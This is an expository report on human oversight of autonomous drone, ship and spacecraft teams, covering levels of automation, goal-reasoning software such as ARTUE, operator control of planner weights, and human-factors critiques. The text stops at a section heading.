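# Human oversight and operator roles in autonomous multi-agent systems for safety-critical missions

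## Objectives, plans and the operator's role

A multi-agent system is a set of machines or programs, called agents, that share a mission and coordinate their actions. The machines may be drones, satellites, rovers or road vehicles. Each agent senses its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out. In a safety-critical mission, a failure can cause death, injury or the loss of something essential, so at least one person normally keeps some authority over the agents while they work. This report calls that person the operator, whether their job title is pilot, flight controller or incident commander.

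Designers decide how much authority the operator has, and over what. Suppose six drones are searching a flooded town at night for people on roofs and in cars, with two rescue boats, batteries that last half an hour, and a radio link that fails behind tall buildings. The town is invented, but the search procedure follows a real project. Cleland-Huang and Agrawal (2020), in *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones*, describe DroneResponse, a system they were developing with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana. An incident commander marks a search area on a map, software divides it into routes, and the drones fly them. When a drone's camera detects a possible victim, the commander looks at the video, confirms the sighting and passes it to a rescue team.

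### Objective, plan and execution

People call a drone "autonomous" whether it holds its course without manual control, plans its own route or chooses what to look for, but these are different abilities. An objective is the result a system should achieve, such as finding everyone stranded in a town. A plan is a way to achieve it, such as having drone 3 search the streets north of the church while drone 4 relays its radio signal. Execution is the flying itself, including steering, hovering and avoiding wires, and it is all that a simple autopilot does.

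Researchers disagree about which of these abilities counts as autonomy. *Autonomy Reconsidered* (Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz) collects competing definitions. Under some, a robot is autonomous if it follows orders that leave the steps open. Others require that no other agent intervene in its decisions about how to pursue its goals. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) goes further and describes autonomy as an agent's ability to generate its own purposes without outside instructions. The "fully autonomous" underwater vehicle in that paper's illustration barely meets this definition, because it gets its waypoints from outside. It has to travel from a to d by way of b and c, though it can replan when it falls behind schedule and even change the order of the mission's priorities.

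Goodrich and colleagues offer a formal treatment that keeps the goal apart from the machine. A task consists of the possible states of the world, the starting states, the goal states, a rule for how the world changes, and a time limit. A robot consists of hardware and an algorithm. They then define a ratio called fulfilment:

fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

The behaviour potential (BP) is the set of all courses of events that the algorithm can produce within the time limit. The success potential (SP) is the subset that pass through a goal state. For a thermostat with a strong enough air conditioner and enough time, SP equals BP, so it scores 1. It always succeeds without help, but someone else chose the temperature. A machine can therefore be fully self-sufficient at a task without setting the goal.

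Space engineers make a similar distinction in practice. GMV's *Autonomy in Space Systems* lists four levels of autonomy from the European standard for operating spacecraft, which the European space standards body reissued in revised form (ECSS, 2025). At E1, controllers on the ground run the mission in real time. At E2, the spacecraft follows a schedule sent from the ground, and at E3 it runs stored procedures in response to events. At E4, it plans and replans on board to meet goals. The scale has no level at which the spacecraft sets its own mission. A separate line of research, goal reasoning, studies software that forms and drops its own goals.

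### In, on and out of the loop

A control loop runs from a machine's sensors to a controller, then to its motors, and back to the sensors as the machine moves. The field's most common terms for the operator's role describe where the operator stands relative to this loop. A human is in the loop when the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene in time, perhaps because the radio link is down. Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" for an operator who still has full authority over the system but has lost track of what the automation is doing.

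Terms such as "human in the loop" fit single actions better than whole systems. A drone may need approval to drop a flotation device but not to turn round at the end of a street. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that "human in the loop" promises very little unless somebody specifies what the human does. A typical definition requires only human input "at some level". They attribute part of the problem to confusing information with control. Someone whom a colleague keeps "in the loop" receives news but normally doesn't act on it, whereas a control loop ends in an instruction. Their argument concerns decision software, such as systems that help to triage patients, and they accept that robots have a real control loop. Their warning still applies to drones, because video from six cameras can inform an operator without providing any means to change the search.

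It is more exact to list the acts that an operator keeps. In the flooded town they could be these:

- Set the objective: find stranded people and guide the boats to them.
- Set limits: stay below 100 metres, keep clear of the power station, come back at a quarter of battery.
- Approve: allow a drone to leave its route and inspect a roof.
- Assist: tell the software that the shape in the tree is a coat.
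- Redirect: send two drones to the school.
- Veto: cancel an announced action before it begins.
- Stop: call every drone home, or land them all.
- Review afterwards: go through the recordings and find out whom the drones missed.

No operator can perform all of these for every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a mixture of approval, monitoring and batch review, in which a person checks many actions together. The mixture would depend on the risk of an action and how easily someone can reverse it. A drone's wrong turn is easier to reverse than sending a boat to the wrong end of town, because the boat may not return in time.

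### Supervisory control, levels and functions

In supervisory control, a person instructs and monitors automation and intervenes when needed, instead of controlling each movement. Much of the early thinking came from undersea work. With an experimental manipulator at MIT in the late 1970s, an operator could record the steps for taking a nut off a bolt, replay them by pressing a button, and take control at any moment.

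The best-known scale for dividing such work comes from the same setting, in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Its ten levels, as Atyabi and colleagues list them, are shown below for the decision of whether drone 3 should leave its route to inspect a roof.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator decides and flies the drone there. |
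| 2 | The computer offers alternatives: go now, finish the street first, send drone 4. |
| 3 | The computer narrows the alternatives down. |
| 4 | The computer suggests one action. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. |
| 6 | The operator has a limited time, say 20 seconds, to veto; then the drone goes. |
| 7 | The drone goes, and the computer then informs the operator. |
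| 8 | The drone goes, and the computer informs the operator only on request. |
| 9 | The drone goes, and the computer determines whether to inform the operator. |
| 10 | The drone goes, and the computer ignores the operator. |

At level 5 the human is in the loop, and the system acts only with the operator's approval. At level 6 the human is on the loop and has a limited time to veto an action. At level 7 the drone acts and then informs the operator, who can still call it back if the message arrives soon enough. From level 8 upwards the operator may never learn that the drone has acted. Goodrich and colleagues point out that the scale describes the relationship between human and robot, namely who starts, ends or interrupts a behaviour, and assumes that the robot is competent. A drone with a bad camera can therefore be at the same level as one with a good camera. Some human-factors researchers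 reject levels altogether.

A single number for a whole system also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Over the town, cameras scan the water, vision software marks shapes that may be people, a person or a program selects a drone to go closer, and the drone flies there. A fire service might automate the scanning and flying almost completely but keep the choice of drone at level 4. "Deciding" in this model covers any choice of action, so it can concern the objective as well as the plan.

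In *What to Automate*, Taylor (2013) defines the "type" of automation as the function it supports and the "level" as the division of control. He links many of automation's unexpected losses in efficiency and safety to designers fixing both in advance. This supports letting the division of control shift during a mission, which requires the operator to know at every moment who is doing what.

### Situation awareness, workload and automation bias

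Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, an operator may see that drone 5 has slowed, understand that rain is blurring its camera, and predict that it will not finish the east bank on this battery. Each step depends on the one before. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) therefore requires a drone to be able to give a reason for any decision it makes. The DroneResponse interface would show, for instance, that a drone is flying at 10 metres because visibility is poor.

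Workload is the demand a task places on attention, thought and action. An operator may miss things when workload is too high and lose focus when it is too low. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. An operator with this bias may send a boat to a floating mannequin because the software labelled it a person, or skip a street because the map shows it as searched.

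These three affect one another. Automation usually lowers an operator's immediate workload, but an operator who no longer handles the details knows less about them and so has little basis for questioning a mistaken suggestion. Parasuraman and colleagues note more generally that automation changes human activity and does not simply replace it.

### Four ways to search the town

**A pilot for each drone.** Six pilots each fly one drone by hand and divide the streets among themselves by radio. The incident commander sets the objective, and people also plan and carry out the search. Each pilot is continuously busy with stick and screen, knows one drone's surroundings well, and hears about the rest of the search second-hand. The town needs six trained people, and flying by handset adds hazards. Cleland-Huang and Agrawal report that a remote pilot can find it very hard to tell which way a drone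 is facing, so a "forward" command may send it in any direction. One drone crashed when it was switched from software to manual control because the handset's throttle was in the wrong position.

**One operator approves the software's proposals.** Software plans six routes, and no drone takes off until the operator approves them. Later, each drone that detects a possible victim hovers until the operator lets it go closer. The operator judges whether the plan is sound and whether the detection is a person. This workload can be low. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) reports a pilot experiment in which people told a team of robots what to remove from an electric-car battery, language models composed and checked an ordered list of steps, and the robots moved only after approval. Participants rated their workload at a mean of 14.95 on the NASA-TLX,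 a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 100. They took about 198 seconds to get from instruction to action, compared with roughly 300 for planning by hand. The sample was small, and the pilot did not compare the interface with another one. The battery also stayed still while participants reviewed the steps, whereas requests would pile up during a flood search. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which deals with software agents, warns that people review requests less well when the requests come too often or under time pressure.

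**One operator supervises the team.** In the river rescue that Agrawal and colleagues model, a drone starts tracking the victim without waiting for approval once its vision software passes a set confidence threshold. It also raises an alert, and the operator confirms or rejects the sighting. The operator contributes facts that the drones lack, such as when the boat will arrive or whether the victim is conscious enough to hold a flotation device. The operator can also make the drone seek approval again before it tracks anyone, for example in weather that the vision software was not trained for. *MOSAIC* (2026), a system for mixed teams of robots, gives its operator three levels of control: driving one robot directly, giving it a task, or changing the mission's points of interest. Supervising in this way means watching for long stretches and then suddenly having to understand one drone out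 of six.

In a flood, a commander may tell a group of search drones to save as many lives as possible within set limits. The drones detect a dozen people on a school roof, dry for the moment, and one faint phone signal from a car in moving water. Their software ranks the two, and may abandon the search of a whole district to follow that ranking. The group is still planning if it applies a rule the commander has fixed, such as "moving water before roofs", but it is setting objectives if it works out for itself what matters most.

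The operator's work then shifts to before and after the flight. The operator states what counts, sets the limits and names the decisions that a person must make, then reviews the record afterward. During the flight, a veto helps only if the operator sees the ranking, understands it and objects before the boats leave. This is hard because even when the ranking is bad, every drone holds its course, avoids the wires and reports on time, as it would in a good search.

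### Several machines, one person

Unlike a single drone, a team of six has to divide up streets, airspace and radio relays and reconcile its observations. Two drones may report the same victim from different angles, and Agrawal and colleagues note that a person may have to decide whether there is one victim or two where satellite positioning is poor. An operator who handles the drones one at a time cannot keep up with this. *GURU* (2026), which covers teams of uncrewed aircraft among other systems, would leave motion and moment-to-moment coordination to the aircraft, while people would set intent and limits, handle exceptions and give authorization.

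A group can also behave in ways that no member does alone. Goodrich and colleagues show that machines can succeed as a team where each would fail alone, but can also get in each other's way. They cite foraging robots that crowd around the home area until adding more robots slows the collection down. In the town, six drones that each head for the strongest phone signal would gather over the market square and leave the suburbs uncovered. An operator who checked the drones one by one would find no fault, because every program would be working as written.

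The operator's attention also limits how many drones one person can supervise. In a simulated search in *Multimodal Interaction with Multiple Co-located Drones in Search and Rescue Missions* (2016), expert operators each handled two or three drones and did better with three, despite the extra monitoring. The study had five participants, so it shows little more than that a trained person can handle three drones in a simulator. The number of machines one operator can handle, which researchers call fan-out, depends on how often each machine needs help and whether several need it at once. The emergency services in Denmark and Spain that took part in the design studies behind *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026) wanted drones that could largely sustain themselves and whose behaviour they could still follow, but these goals conflict when one person watches the whole fleet.

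Researchers disagree about whether a group of machines that sets or revises its own objectives, within limits, is good enough for missions in which failure can kill, and about what people should still do if it is. The technical approach treats reliance on people as a weakness to remove through engineering. Its ideal, as Atyabi and colleagues describe it, is a vehicle that needs no human input and works from its own sensors. The human-factors approach treats the people and the machines as one system, and designs the work around what information each needs, what each must do and what each must be able to stop for the mission to succeed.

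## Software that chooses its own goals

Goal reasoning, in which software forms, ranks and drops its own goals during a mission, takes the technical approach furthest. When a street is blocked, an ordinary planner looks for another route to the same destination, but a goal-reasoning agent can also drop that destination and pursue a different goal. If the agent did this reliably without calling the operator, there would be much less reason to keep one on duty during the mission.

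### From a wrong prediction to a new goal

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced a design for such software, goal-driven autonomy. In the flooded town, it could work like this for one drone:

1. Predict. Along with a route, the planner produces a list of what the drone should observe on the way. At ten past two, drone 5 should see a footbridge below it.
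2. Detect a discrepancy. The camera shows open water.
3. Explain it. The drone may be off course, the river may have risen over the bridge, or the bridge may have collapsed. The church tower is where the map puts it, so the drone is on course, and timber floating downstream points to a collapse.
4. Form a goal. A stored rule links wreckage drifting towards a boat with the goal of warning its crew.
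5. Rank it. The warning outranks the search of the east bank, which goes back on the list.
6. Replan. The drone climbs until it regains its radio link, sends the warning and resumes the search.

The operator never asked for a warning about wreckage. But a wrong explanation would make every later step useless. If fog had merely hidden the bridge, then even with perfect execution, the drone would interrupt its search to warn a crew about wreckage that doesn't exist.

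Most discrepancies need no response. A drone that formed a new goal for every broken street light would never finish its task, so somebody has to specify which differences matter. In *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha note that goal-driven agents require substantial knowledge of their domain, including what counts as a discrepancy and how to resolve it. The paper presents an algorithm that learns this knowledge and stores it as cases.

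### ARTUE and its critics

Molineaux and colleagues built an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) and put it in charge of a simulated Navy ship. The simulator was the TAO Sandbox, a tool from the University of Southern California for training naval officers. *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox* (Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues, 2009) describes earlier work to begin adapting it for research on intelligent agents. ARTUE's planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones and tries to predict outside events as well as the results of its own actions. Rules written for the naval setting turn explanations into goals. The agent ranks these goals by intensity, which the programmers fixed in advance for each one.

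*Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) summarises the three test missions. In Scouting, the ship is identifying nearby vessels when a submarine attacks unexpectedly, and it must then identify and destroy the submarine too. In Iceberg, it is carrying cargo when a severe storm arises, and it must seek shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship. In SubHunt, it must destroy a submarine while sweeping the mines the submarine lays.

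Molineaux and colleagues compared ARTUE with two simpler versions of it. PLAN1 planned once and kept to that plan. REPLAN made new plans when things went wrong, but always for the original goal. ARTUE, which could change its goals, did better than both, and the researchers concluded that every component was necessary to its performance.

These missions favour an agent that can change its goals. A ship whose only goal is to deliver cargo will do badly when the test also counts rescued sailors. The comparison shows that a fixed, narrow goal is a handicap when circumstances change, but not that a separate goal-reasoning component is the best remedy. McKenney and Ruml make this objection by comparing the component to a carburettor. An engine stops working without its carburettor, but fuel injection may still be better.

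Their alternative gives the agent one permanent goal, to minimise cost, and puts a price on events. In their test a Navy ship protects cargo ships from submarines that it can detect only from an adjacent square. Moving costs 1. A hit on a cargo ship costs 20 and its destruction 80, while the figures for the Navy ship are 10 and 40. Before each move, the program generates 30 possible worlds that fit its observations so far, with submarines in different places. It then scores each available action:

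score of an action = average, over the sampled worlds, of (cost of the action + lowest cost of the next five steps)

The ship takes the action with the lowest score. McKenney and Ruml ran this method three times on each of 200 random worlds. Each world was a seven-by-seven grid with four cargo ships and one to three submarines. The method had a lower average penalty than standing still, moving at random, patrolling a fixed rectangle, or patrolling and moving to protect ships under attack. Only a version that could see every submarine did better. The ship also began to patrol without being programmed to.

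However, the test did not include ARTUE. The two patrol strategies resemble PLAN1 and REPLAN, so the test shows that a good planner can beat weaker alternatives to ARTUE on a small grid with unlimited time to compute each move. It is still unclear which design copes better with surprises.

Which side is right matters little to an operator, because under either design a ship can stop one activity and start another without an order. In Scouting, ARTUE applies a stored rule to switch from identifying vessels to destroying one, which on a real ship would be a decision to use force.

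### Tests on real vehicles

Most of this research has stayed in simulation. When researchers put a goal-driven agent on an underwater vehicle, the control software at one point miscalculated the vehicle's motion, and the vehicle strayed well off course. The agent received no report of this and could not detect a discrepancy because its data looked normal. In 2021, another group was still running goal-driven autonomy only in simulation and used a different controller on its underwater vehicles.

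*A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* extends the idea to teams. One agent selects and orders goals for several vehicles, allowing for goals that must come before others. Some of the optimisation methods in the paper's experiment could balance cost against reward in a real-time underwater setting. More recently, in work connected with military trials in 2025, engineers trained teams of underwater vehicles in a simulator linked to an AI engine, then ran the resulting tactics in both simulated and live environments. These tactics help vehicles do a task together, which is easier to test than a decision about whether to abandon it. NASA's Starling satellites have chosen their own observations in orbit, but engineers had fixed the purpose of those observations.

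### The case for removing the operator

Lost communication is the most practical argument for letting software choose its own goals. In *Challenges and Progress in Behavior-Based Adaptive Autonomy*, Balasuriya, Mayer and Fry list several reasons operators cannot reach uncrewed vehicles in real time: bad conditions, rules that restrict transmissions in ecologically sensitive areas, jamming by an adversary, and the need to stay hidden. An underwater vehicle usually has to surface to consult anyone. Waiting for approval can also be the most dangerous option, such as when a drone has ten minutes of battery left and water is rising around a car.

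Even with a working link, an operator's response may be out of date by the time they have looked at six video feeds, understood what has changed and decided what to do. Mission planners also cannot foresee everything that will happen. *Onboard Scheduling and Execution for an Autonomous Europa Lander Mission* examines a simulated lander on a moon of Jupiter, where a radio signal takes more than half an hour to arrive and the lander has a short, fixed lifetime. Planning on board, with feedback from each completed activity, made the mission more consistently productive than static plans did. But the lander was still working towards measures of scientific value that people had supplied, so the result supports on-board planning more than it supports machines choosing their own goals.

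Advocates of full autonomy can add that operators get tired, misread displays and answer late. An operator who must approve a goal without time to assess it causes delay without contributing any judgement. Human-factors researchers reply that designers should fix the operator's job instead of abolishing it.

The strength of these arguments depends on what else the vehicle could do. A drone that loses its link can enter a fallback state, such as hovering, landing or flying home. If the fallback is safe and does little harm to the mission, the drone has little need to choose a new goal. On Europa, pausing would waste part of a short mission, but nobody would die. Over the flooded town, a drone that flies home leaves a street unsearched, so the argument for letting it decide is much stronger. Even there, the argument applies only while the drone is out of contact. It does not justify taking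 authority away from an operator who can see the situation and has time to respond.

### What "its own goals" means

The goals of these agents come from people in a fairly direct way. ARTUE's programmers wrote the rules that create goals and the intensities that rank them. A later version, M-ARTUE, replaced many of these rules with three general motives: achieving the operator's goals, conserving resources and options, and visiting new places. It scores each possible goal by adding up how well a plan for that goal would serve each motive, with each motive weighted by its current urgency:

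score of a goal = sum, over all motives, of (urgency of the motive × how well the plan serves it)

M-ARTUE had no task-specific rules but performed about as well as ARTUE in a simulation of Mars rovers. Its designers still chose its motives and the formulas for calculating their urgency.

The same arithmetic can decide where a rescue drone goes. Suppose drone 3 has to choose between the twelve people on the school roof and the one person in the car in moving water. The software gives each task two ratings from 0 to 1, one for the number of people and one for the danger they are in. The number of people has a weight of 0.6. The table shows what happens when someone raises the weight for danger from 0.5 to 0.9.

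| Task | People | Danger | Score with danger at 0.5 | Score with danger at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School roof | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Car in the water | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The drone goes to the school with the lower weight and to the car with the higher one, and the choice switches at a weight of about 0.77. The flood and the drone's camera, route planning and flying skill are the same in both cases. The weight reflects a judgement about how to compare twelve people at low risk with one person at high risk, and a programmer may have made that judgement months earlier.

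So the drone chooses its own goal only in the sense that nobody selected or approved the task that night. People supplied the values behind the choice, perhaps without realising what those values would lead it to do over this town. The values can also be hard to track during a mission. In M-ARTUE, exploring becomes less urgent over time, while the operator's goals become more urgent the longer they remain unmet. A drone built this way could choose differently at two o'clock and three o'clock although nobody had changed its settings.

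### Giving the operator control of the weights

Since one weight can redirect a drone, designers could let the operator adjust the weights during the mission. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes an MIT experiment that tried this with a planner's objective function, the formula that scores possible plans. Thirty students and researchers, only one with military experience, each supervised four simulated vehicles: two unarmed aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. They had to search an area, track targets and destroy hostile ones when their orders allowed it.

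The vehicles divided the work by auction. Each vehicle bid on a task according to how much the task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder took it. The vehicles could swap tasks among themselves without waiting for the control station. Operators could not assign a task to a particular vehicle, but they could create search tasks and accept, change or reject proposed schedules. Only operators could identify targets and approve weapon launches.

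Each participant used one of three interfaces. The first had a fixed objective function. The second let the operator select one of five priorities at a time: covering ground, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. The third let the operator select any combination of them. Selected priorities had a weight of 1 and unselected ones 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of 0 when unselected, so that the planner would not schedule attacks without the operator's permission. Each participant flew two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes.

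Control over the weights made no significant difference to overall mission performance, which the researchers measured by area covered, targets found, time spent tracking and hostile targets destroyed. It did seem to help situation awareness. Operators who could combine priorities answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other two groups, although one of the comparisons narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups with adjustable weights were better than the fixed group at relabelling unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. Adjusting the weights did not measurably increase workload. At two points in the changing mission, operators who could combine priorities answered messages faster than the fixed group.

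The findings on trust were less clear. The group with the most flexible interface, which let users combine priorities, gave the highest ratings for its own performance and confidence, but the groups did not differ in satisfaction with the planner's schedules. One participant who used that interface still complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

The operators who could select only one priority found more targets than the others in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding targets was the main order. But they also changed their settings an average of 28.3 times, compared with 12.4 for the group that could combine priorities. Three of them destroyed a hostile target while their orders prohibited it, which nobody in the other groups did. Every launch needed the operator's approval, so all three had approved a forbidden attack. Clare and colleagues suspect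 that the constant switching made errors more likely, though they could not rule out inexperience or poor training.

The experiment had about ten people per interface, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in performance. The simulated sensors never made a mistake. Clare and colleagues leave open whether operators improved on what software could achieve alone or only chose better weights than the programmers had. They also describe an earlier study of six participants, in which the plans with the best mission time and target value came from an interface that did not let people change the weights. Participants who could change the weights applied their own tolerance for risk. This lowered their plans' scores, but the scoring left out the risks they were trying to avoid.

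### What testing can establish

Before a safety-critical system enters service, its developers need evidence that it will behave acceptably. A fixed goal gives them something to test against. They can vary the starting conditions, run the planner, and check whether it reaches the goal without doing anything forbidden. The fulfilment ratio of Goodrich and colleagues works this way and requires a fixed set of goal states. If a drone drops its search to follow a phone signal and finds the phone, the flight succeeds only if it is judged by the new goal.

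Letting goals change during a mission also multiplies the number of cases. One drone with ten possible goals and five changes can follow 10 × 9⁵, or 590,490, sequences of goals, without counting variations in weather or batteries. In a team, one drone's new goal can change what the others should do.

If all goals come from a finite list of rules, engineers can still inspect each rule, confirm that the ranking works as designed, and prove that plans avoid forbidden states, provided that the software's model of the world is correct. They cannot show in advance that the drone will explain an unforeseen event correctly, or that it will then form the goal a sensible commander would want. This matters because unforeseen events are a large part of the reason for using goal reasoning. Engineers can show even less in advance about agents that keep learning after their tests, and about language-model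 planners, which can propose goals that are not on any list.

Operating limits are a partial solution. A small, separate program can sit between the planner and the motors and block any command that would take the drone above 100 metres or into the airspace around the power station. Because these checks do not depend on the drone's goal, engineers can verify the program once rather than again for each new goal.

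However, the limits have to be rules that the software cannot break. In McKenney and Ruml's simulation, losing a cargo ship carries a penalty of 80 and losing the Navy ship a penalty of 40, so on the last move the Navy ship should sacrifice itself to save a cargo ship. This is sensible in their game, but it shows that an agent that minimises penalties will accept any loss that prevents a bigger one. If flying over the power station merely carries a high penalty, the drone will do it when the expected gain is high enough.

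A poorly chosen limit can also leave the drone with no safe move. A rule to return when a quarter of the battery remains fails if a headwind means the trip home needs a third. The software has to keep checking whether it can still reach a safe landing place, and turn back while it can. Every such check depends on sensors. A boundary check that used the underwater vehicle's faulty motion estimate would have missed the deviation too. Dannenhauer, in *Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents*, aims to build agents that detect when their own behaviour has exceeded its boundaries, but an agent that monitors itself with bad data has the same problem, and an independent position sensor would help more.

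Drones can obey every limit and still fail their mission. Six drones could stay below 100 metres, avoid the power station and land with battery to spare, but never search the suburbs. Limits on individual drones also don't prevent some group failures, such as all six flying home to recharge at once. A rule that one drone must always stay over each district would address this, but the drones would need to communicate to follow it, and lost communication was one of the main reasons for giving them more freedom.

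### Whether this is good enough

The experiments show that software can respond usefully to surprises by changing its goals, but they are too small to measure how often it would choose a goal that gets someone killed. McKenney and Ruml's 600 runs were a large test by the standards of this research. Yet even 600 independent runs without a serious error would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such errors occur in fewer than about one mission in 200, which could be far too many for a rescue service. The runs would also be weak evidence of how the software would perform in a real flood, with its faulty cameras and misleading phone signals.

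This is enough to justify letting software choose among goals that people have already examined, within independently enforced limits, when nobody can reach the vehicle and a bad choice would lose only time or data. A lander on Europa meets these conditions, but the flooded town does not, because a bad choice there could send the only nearby boat away from someone who is drowning. The fire service should at least set the weights itself and test them on past floods before the drones fly. While the radio link works, the commander should see any goal change a drone proposes and have time to refuse it before a boat moves.

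## The human-factors case for designing people and machines together

A commander who can refuse a drone's goal still has to judge that goal well. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have argued for more than forty years that automation makes such judgments harder. They want engineers to design the person's work together with the machine's behaviour, instead of leaving people whatever tasks the software cannot do.

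### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known version of the argument. It is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers who consider operators unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them. In practice, operators must watch the automation and take over when it fails.

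Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while beginners overshoot and swing around the target. An operator who has only monitored the process for years may perform like a beginner again. When they take over, the plant is probably behaving abnormally, so they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Some manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time for this.

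Even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. One battery lasts that long over the flooded town. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Even an alert operator cannot retrace the decisions of a computer that weighs more factors, more quickly, than a person can, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail.

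Bainbridge suggests that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator. She also suggests that automation should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. For example, a drone that has to lean further and further into the wind to hold its position should report this before it runs out of power. She concludes that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. A fire service that buys self-flying drones to save money on pilots may have to spend some of the savings on simulator training.

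She writes that the response to a failure that develops within seconds must be automatic and reliable, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Shutdown should also be automatic where it is simple and cheap. Her paper is a short synthesis of earlier studies and industrial experience, so it explains how operators can lose their ability to intervene but does not measure how much they lose.

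### Seven myths about autonomy

Thirty years later, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, attacked the idea that more autonomy is always the solution. They reject these seven beliefs:

1. Autonomy is a single quality. The word can mean self-sufficiency, which is the ability to manage without help, or self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control.
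2. Levels of autonomy are a sound basis for planning new systems. Different parts of a mission need different divisions of work, and these change as it goes on.
3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add. It actually describes how a machine, its work and its situation fit together.
4. Autonomous systems are autonomous. No machine or person is competent in every situation. A household thermostat runs itself indoors but was not built to work outdoors in Antarctica.
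5. Full autonomy removes the need to work with people. The most challenging deployments, including military drones, planetary rovers and disaster robots, have relied on human experts.
6. Machines simply replace or multiply human effort. A household robot changes its owner's chore into setting goals, monitoring progress and correcting mistakes.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable. Automation creates new coordination work and new kinds of error, and organisations tend to use any spare capacity to demand more work at a faster pace.

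The two meanings of autonomy lead to two design errors. NASA's controllers let the early Mars rovers do less on their own than the rovers were capable of, because failure would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, gives a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, such as letting a drone that confuses mannequins with people send boats without approval. Even a machine whose freedom matches its abilities can cause trouble if those working with it cannot tell what it is doing or when it will finish.

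The sixth claim has the most evidence behind it. Automation changes the operator's task, which can help or hurt performance, so a fire service can't assume that each task it automates will leave less work for people. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and now had to check the computer too. She also cites experiments in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, while an autopilot improved control in a more complex cockpit simulator.

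An engineer could accept the sixth claim and still remove the person, reasoning that partial automation is the real problem and the software should do the whole job. The fifth claim is meant to rule out that conclusion, but the evidence for it is weaker. A list of deployments from 2013 shows only that the machines of that time needed experts. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that people were there not only to make up for the machines' shortcomings, but also because joint work was, or should have been, part of the mission. Comparing robot teams with and without an operator would test this better.

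### Why one scale cannot describe a system

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, reached a similar conclusion in a 2012 report that Bradshaw and colleagues quote at length. The report recommended that the department stop debating how to define levels of autonomy. The board considered levels reasonable for describing what a system was doing, but unsuitable for setting development milestones. People often misread Sheridan's ten-level scale as meaning that a vehicle works at one level at a time and that engineers should progress through the levels in order.

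A mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous, and the division of work between people and machines can change for each. Drone 3 may need approval to descend towards a roof, but nobody can give that approval if the drone's radio link fails.

The levels don't always form a clear order either. One drone might act at once and explain its decision fully, while another gives the operator 20 seconds to object but no reasons for its decision. The second drone ranks lower on the scale, even though its operator may have less control. Bradshaw and colleagues add that a scale for dividing up tasks leaves out how people and machines can help each other with the same task.

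Some practitioners have reached similar conclusions. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had given pilots a strict hierarchy of automation levels. As they gained experience, these airlines instead let pilots choose whatever combination of features suited the situation. Nobody at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful.

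The same two researchers also tried to assign levels of automation to real work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they returned to a 1998 nuclear control-room study for which experts had classified six scenarios by degree of automation. They counted how often automatic devices acted, how long the devices ran and how much people did by hand. By combining these figures with different formulas, they could justify almost any classification, but they could not reproduce the experts' original one.

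Levels of automation still have defenders, who value them as a simple vocabulary and see no established replacement. Car engineers have adopted their own scale. The model of Parasuraman and colleagues avoids part of the problem by assigning a separate level to each of four functions. A level can still describe one decision at one moment, such as whether drone 3 may inspect a roof. But a contract for a "level 6 fleet" does not specify which actions the operator can veto, what information the operator will see, or what happens if nobody responds.

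### Coactive Design

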